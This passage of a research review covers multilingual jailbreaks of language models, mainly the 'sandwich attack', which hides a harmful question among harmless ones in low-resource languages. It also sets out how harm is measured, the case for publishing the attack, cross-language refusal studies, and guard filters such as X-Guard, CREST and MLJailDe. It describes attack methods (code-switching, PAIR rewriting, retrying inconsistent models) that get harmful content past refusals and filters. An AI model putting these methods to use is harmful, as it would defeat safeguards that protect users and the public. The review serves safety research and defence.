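StrongREJECT gives a score of zero to refusals and to compliant replies with nothing specific or convincing in them. Souly and colleagues checked it against human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overestimated harm by 0.48 on average, an earlier judge prompt for GPT-4 by 0.21, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. Upadhayay and Behzadan used a different prompt and reviewed the labels themselves, so their error could be smaller, but they did not measure how useful the replies were.

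The questions were also a problem. When Souly and colleagues searched existing collections for good test questions, they kept only 35 of the 390 in the Forbidden Question Set. They dropped questions that any of nine well-known models would answer without a jailbreak, as well as near-duplicates, vague questions and some whole categories, including government and politics. Many of the rejected questions may have been good tests, but the low number kept is consistent with how often GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the set when asked plainly.

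Souly and colleagues also found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. They applied 37 jailbreaks, including translation into four low-resource languages, to harmless multiple-choice exam questions and tested GPT-4o on the altered questions. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to lower its scores the most. A later article, *How to evaluate jailbreak methods* (Bowen, Emmons and colleagues, 2024), counts translation attacks among the "empty jailbreaks" that it says deserve less attention from researchers.

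This conclusion may be too harsh for the sandwich attack. Bard's harmful questions were in Vietnamese, which models handle far better than Scots Gaelic, and a model that writes a language well has less reason to produce nonsense in it. The loss of quality also depends on the task. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals, and checked whether the answers were correct. They define the "jailbreak tax" as the share of a model's original accuracy that is lost:

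jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The tax varied widely between methods that were about equally good at getting past refusals. Showing the model many examples of compliance reduced accuracy almost not at all, while PAIR, a method in which another model keeps rewriting the request, reduced accuracy in maths by up to 92%. Yet PAIR was one of the two methods that Bowen and colleagues singled out as truly effective. Rewriting a maths problem can easily spoil it, whereas answering the StrongREJECT questions takes only facts that a person could find online within an hour.

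None of these studies tested the sandwich attack, so it is not known how useful its 167 unsafe answers are. Researchers could test this by instructing a model to refuse maths, putting a maths problem in the middle position, and checking the answer.

### The case for publishing

The April preprint begins with an ethics statement, omitted from the workshop version, in which Upadhayay and Behzadan defend publishing the attack. They acknowledge that the attack is cheap and easy to design and that others could use it to obtain harmful content. They argue that sharing the full details is worth the risk because it helps researchers and developers find and fix the causes of such attacks and encourages cooperation on multilingual safety. They also condemn any misuse.

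The case for describing the weakness is stronger than the case for publishing every detail. Both versions of the paper include complete prompts and harmful answers, which developers could have received privately. Souly and colleagues point out that sharing a new jailbreak is riskier than sharing a single harmful answer, because people can apply the jailbreak to any question. But they also wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, jailbreaks had done little real-world harm beyond minor damage to companies' reputations.

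The preprint has an "Ethics and Disclosure" statement, but Upadhayay and Behzadan don't mention whether they warned the developers before publishing. Shen and colleagues, whose questions they used, had reported their own findings to the companies concerned.

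## Newer models and filters for mixed-language prompts

No one seems to have published a rerun of the original sandwich prompts on current models, so the attack's present success rate is unknown. Several studies from 2026 test the weakness it exploits, which is that models refuse harmful requests less reliably outside English. Others test filters that could catch a harmful mixed-language prompt.

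### Refusal outside English

Marx and Dunaiski tested models of the GPT-4o generation in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, and labelled every reply by hand. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of their single translated prompts, with rates of 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. These rates represent only about eight and six answers, because the researchers kept just the 47 MultiJail prompts that survived machine translation best. They found no significant link between language and harmful answers (p = 0.089), but English had the lowest rate on every model, so the sample may have been too small to confirm a modest gap. Longer conversations still often led to harmful answers, including in English, where 53% to 84% of them did, depending on the model.

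A success rate combines several causes. A model may be poorly protected in general, the prompt may be hard to refuse in any language, or something may go wrong in one language only. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separated these causes with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Exam designers use it to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is, both from the same set of answers. Here the students are models, the questions are harmful prompts, and a safe reply counts as correct. The probability of a safe reply is:

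P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

In the first bracket, θ is the model's general safety and δ adjusts it for the language. In the second, β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty that this prompt has in this language. The number α sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, and σ converts the result into a probability. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero.

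If models do worse on every prompt in Swahili, the data alone can't show whether Swahili is harder overall or each prompt is individually harder in Swahili. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most consistently across languages and held τ close to zero for them, which gave the scale fixed points.

They ran each of the 315 MultiJail prompts ten times in each of ten languages on 61 model configurations, and collected 1.9 million replies. The configurations were 16 models, mostly small and cheap, at up to four randomness settings each. GPT-5.2 judged the replies, and its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.80 and 0.83).

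| Model family | Models | Configurations | Unsafe answers (%) | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6 | 0 |
| Claude | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4 | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8 | 0 |
| Grok | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0 | 4 |

GPT and Claude models were generally safer in English, as earlier work would predict. English was the least safe language in 22 configurations, but most of these are the same few Grok models at different settings. If each model is counted once, English was the least safe language in 6 of 16 models.

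The Grok models gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A check found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's replies, so a failure to understand the prompts probably doesn't explain the lower rate in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the analysis with XSafety, another multilingual set of harmful prompts. Again, 22 configurations were least safe in English, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had replaced eight Grok ones. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be specific to MultiJail, but which models show it depends on the prompts.

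In low-resource languages, the weakness was inconsistency. The same prompt more often drew both safe and unsafe replies across the ten attempts, which helps an attacker who can retry, as Upadhayay and Behzadan did with some models.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. This seems to conflict with the strong correlation that Marx and Dunaiski found between translation quality and jailbreak success, but they compared averages for a few languages in long conversations, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared individual prompts. A few bad translations did matter, such as a MultiJail prompt in which "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". The English prompts had problems too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 harmless or mostly harmless.

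### African languages and code-switching

*TukaBench* tests newer and larger models, although their developers have since released successors. It has harmful prompts in English and seven African languages, and it separates refusals from "deflections", which are off-target replies that usually mean the model did not understand the prompt. The averages below cover six of the African languages.

| Model | Harmful, English (%) | Harmful, African languages (%) | Deflected, English (%) | Deflected, African languages (%) |
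|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.5 | 23.5 | 4.5 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 21.9 | 44.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 7.3 | 25.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9 | 11.6 | 3.4 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4 | 18.5 | 5.6 | 20.4 |

Changing the language mostly increased deflections rather than harmful answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, is the clear exception. Grok 4.3 was again less safe in English. DeepSeek was safer in English, as Marx and Dunaiski also found, so the reversal Zhang and colleagues report for it may not hold generally.

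The content of a prompt could matter as much as its language. For one set, the researchers rewrote standard English prompts to refer to African places and institutions. With this change, GPT-5.2's rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 7% in English, and from an average of about 3% to 11% in the African languages.

These rates may be too low. The judge model, GPT-4.1, agreed with native speakers on only 65% of labels, with agreement ranging from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili. When native speakers labelled GPT-5.2's replies to 50 of the prompts, they found 25.7% harmful. The judge labelled only about 12% of GPT-5.2's replies harmful on average, even on the set of prompts where GPT-5.2 did worst. The 50 prompts may have been unusually effective, but the judge probably missed some harmful answers.

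The benchmark also has prompts that code-switch between an African language and English. All six models in the comparison gave fewer harmful answers on average to these prompts than to the same prompts entirely in the African language, with decreases of 0.9 to 7.9 percentage points. Deflections also became rarer, so refusals rose, from about 76% to 83% for GPT-5.2. The English words probably helped the models understand the requests, and the models refused most of the requests they understood.

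This fits Upadhayay and Behzadan's impression that English text in a prompt makes refusal more likely. Yoo and colleagues, in contrast, found that code-switched questions usually worked better than single-language ones, but their questions mixed about eight languages and their models were older. Neither experiment reproduces the sandwich layout.

### Models checking their own answers

One possible defence is to have a model check its answer for harm before the user sees it. Upadhayay and Behzadan tested this in 2024 on answers that the sandwich attack had drawn from GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini Pro. Each model scored its own answers from 0 to 100 on six factors: degree of harm, potential danger, misleading information, accuracy, offensive content and disregard for ethics. GPT-4 scored the same answers for comparison. The models first scored the mixed-language text, then translated it into English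 and scored it again.

The scores rose after translation for all three models, which suggests that the models had overlooked harm in the mixed text. GPT-4's labels in the main experiment had the same problem. The choice of translator may also matter, since Claude 3 Opus labelled more of its own answers safe when it translated them itself than when Google's service did.

Upadhayay and Behzadan conclude that self-checking is ineffective for mixed languages, but they did not test a complete defence, in which a model would block answers that scored above some limit. They also conclude that GPT-4 is the best at recognising harm, because its scores rose the most after translation. The larger increase could equally mean that GPT-4 had missed more harm before translation. On the untranslated text, Gemini Pro gave its own answers higher scores than GPT-4 gave them. Without human scores, it is hard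 to tell which model was right.

### X-Guard

If models recognise harm better in English, a filter can translate the text first. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built a guard model on this principle. It works in three steps:

1. A language detector identifies the language and checks whether the text has the form of a sandwich attack. English text goes straight to step 3.
2. A translation model turns everything else into English. It translates a sandwich prompt one question at a time, so it never has to handle the mixture as a whole.
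3. A classifier with about 3 billion parameters reads the English, writes a short assessment, and labels the text safe or unsafe.

They built the translator by further training mBART-50, which covers about 50 languages, to cover 132. To train the classifier, they collected about 100,000 prompts and answers and had several automated judges label them. A text counted as unsafe if at least two judges labeled it unsafe.

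They then tested X-Guard on 100 sandwich prompts in Nepali, Persian, Maithili, Arabic and Vietnamese. Half had a harmful question in the middle, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. X-Guard labelled 83% correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard model from Meta. With only 100 prompts, the 95% intervals are wide (74–89% and 52–71%), but they do not overlap, so X-Guard was very probably better on this test.

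The paper's F1 scores combine missed attacks and false alarms in one number. If the scores are averages over safe and unsafe prompts, they match only two possibilities for each filter. Either all its mistakes were missed attacks, or all were false alarms. Missed attacks seem more likely in languages that a filter handles poorly. If all the mistakes were missed attacks, X-Guard caught 33 of the 50 harmful prompts and Llama Guard caught 12.

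The test favoured X-Guard in some ways. Llama Guard 3 officially supports eight languages, none of which were among the five in the test. The original mBART-50 already covered four of those five, but it lacked several of the languages in the 2024 prompts. All 100 prompts also followed one template, which the detector was designed to recognise. An attacker could change the layout, and the paper doesn't report how often the detector would still catch the attack.

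X-Guard was 97.2% accurate in English but only 70.4% across 132 languages. The classifier always receives English text, so the drop must come from earlier steps, including Google's translation of the test material into the other languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to failures of their own translator. The translator averaged 39.7 on BLEU, a standard 0-to-100 measure of translation quality, in the languages that mBART-50 already covered and 19.1 in the new ones.

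Even in some widely spoken languages, X-Guard was less accurate than Llama Guard. It scored 70.4% in French and 70.8% in Spanish, compared with Llama Guard's 87.2% and 80.6%, although it did better than Llama Guard in German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai. X-Guard's developers call it a proof of concept that needs more training before real use.

### Filters that don't translate

Other filters classify the original text directly, which avoids translation errors during use. Bansal and Mishra (2025) describe one from the company Repello AI in *CREST*. They grouped 100 languages into eight clusters by how similarly an existing multilingual model represents them, then trained the filter on 13 well-resourced languages from across the clusters. They expected what it learned to carry over to related languages.

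They tested CREST on the code-switched questions of Yoo and colleagues. Its two versions had F1 scores of 92.5 and 93.2, compared with 76.9 for Llama Guard 3 and 90.6 for PolyGuard, a larger filter trained on 17 languages. These questions were all meant to be harmful, so the scores don't measure false alarms, and a filter that blocked everything would get 100. Since no false alarms were possible, the F1 scores imply that CREST caught about 86–87% of the questions and Llama Guard about 62%. Llama Guard's many misses here make it more plausible that its mistakes on the sandwich prompts were also missed attacks.

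CREST did less well on a benchmark of culturally specific content that its developers had not machine-translated, where its larger version scored 56.8 and PolyGuard scored 75.7. The developers did not test CREST on sandwich prompts. Most of the text in these prompts is harmless, so a filter could easily classify the whole prompt by its harmless parts.

*One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MLJailDe, which learns to recognise jailbreak prompts whatever their language. Training moves the model's internal representations of jailbreak prompts in different languages closer together and further from those of harmless prompts. Jiang and colleagues translated 540 English prompts into ten low-resource languages. They kept a translated jailbreak only if its meaning survived translation back into English and it still worked on a model.

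MLJailDe's best F1 score across 11 languages was 98.5, and its average over five training runs was 97.3. When the researchers left one language at a time out of the training data, it still averaged 97.1 on the missing language. Multilingual training data was essential, because the detector caught only 10.6% of jailbreak prompts when trained on English alone. Filtering the translations added less. Training on unfiltered translations gave an F1 score of 96.7, and the difference could be due to chance given how much the five runs varied.

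GPT-5, a general model, was also a strong competitor, reaching 95.5 when Jiang and colleagues simply asked it whether each prompt was safe. The 660 test prompts are versions of 60 English originals, so they are less varied than 660 separately written prompts would be. Each prompt is in a single language, so the test doesn't show whether MLJailDe would detect one harmful question among several harmless ones in other languages.
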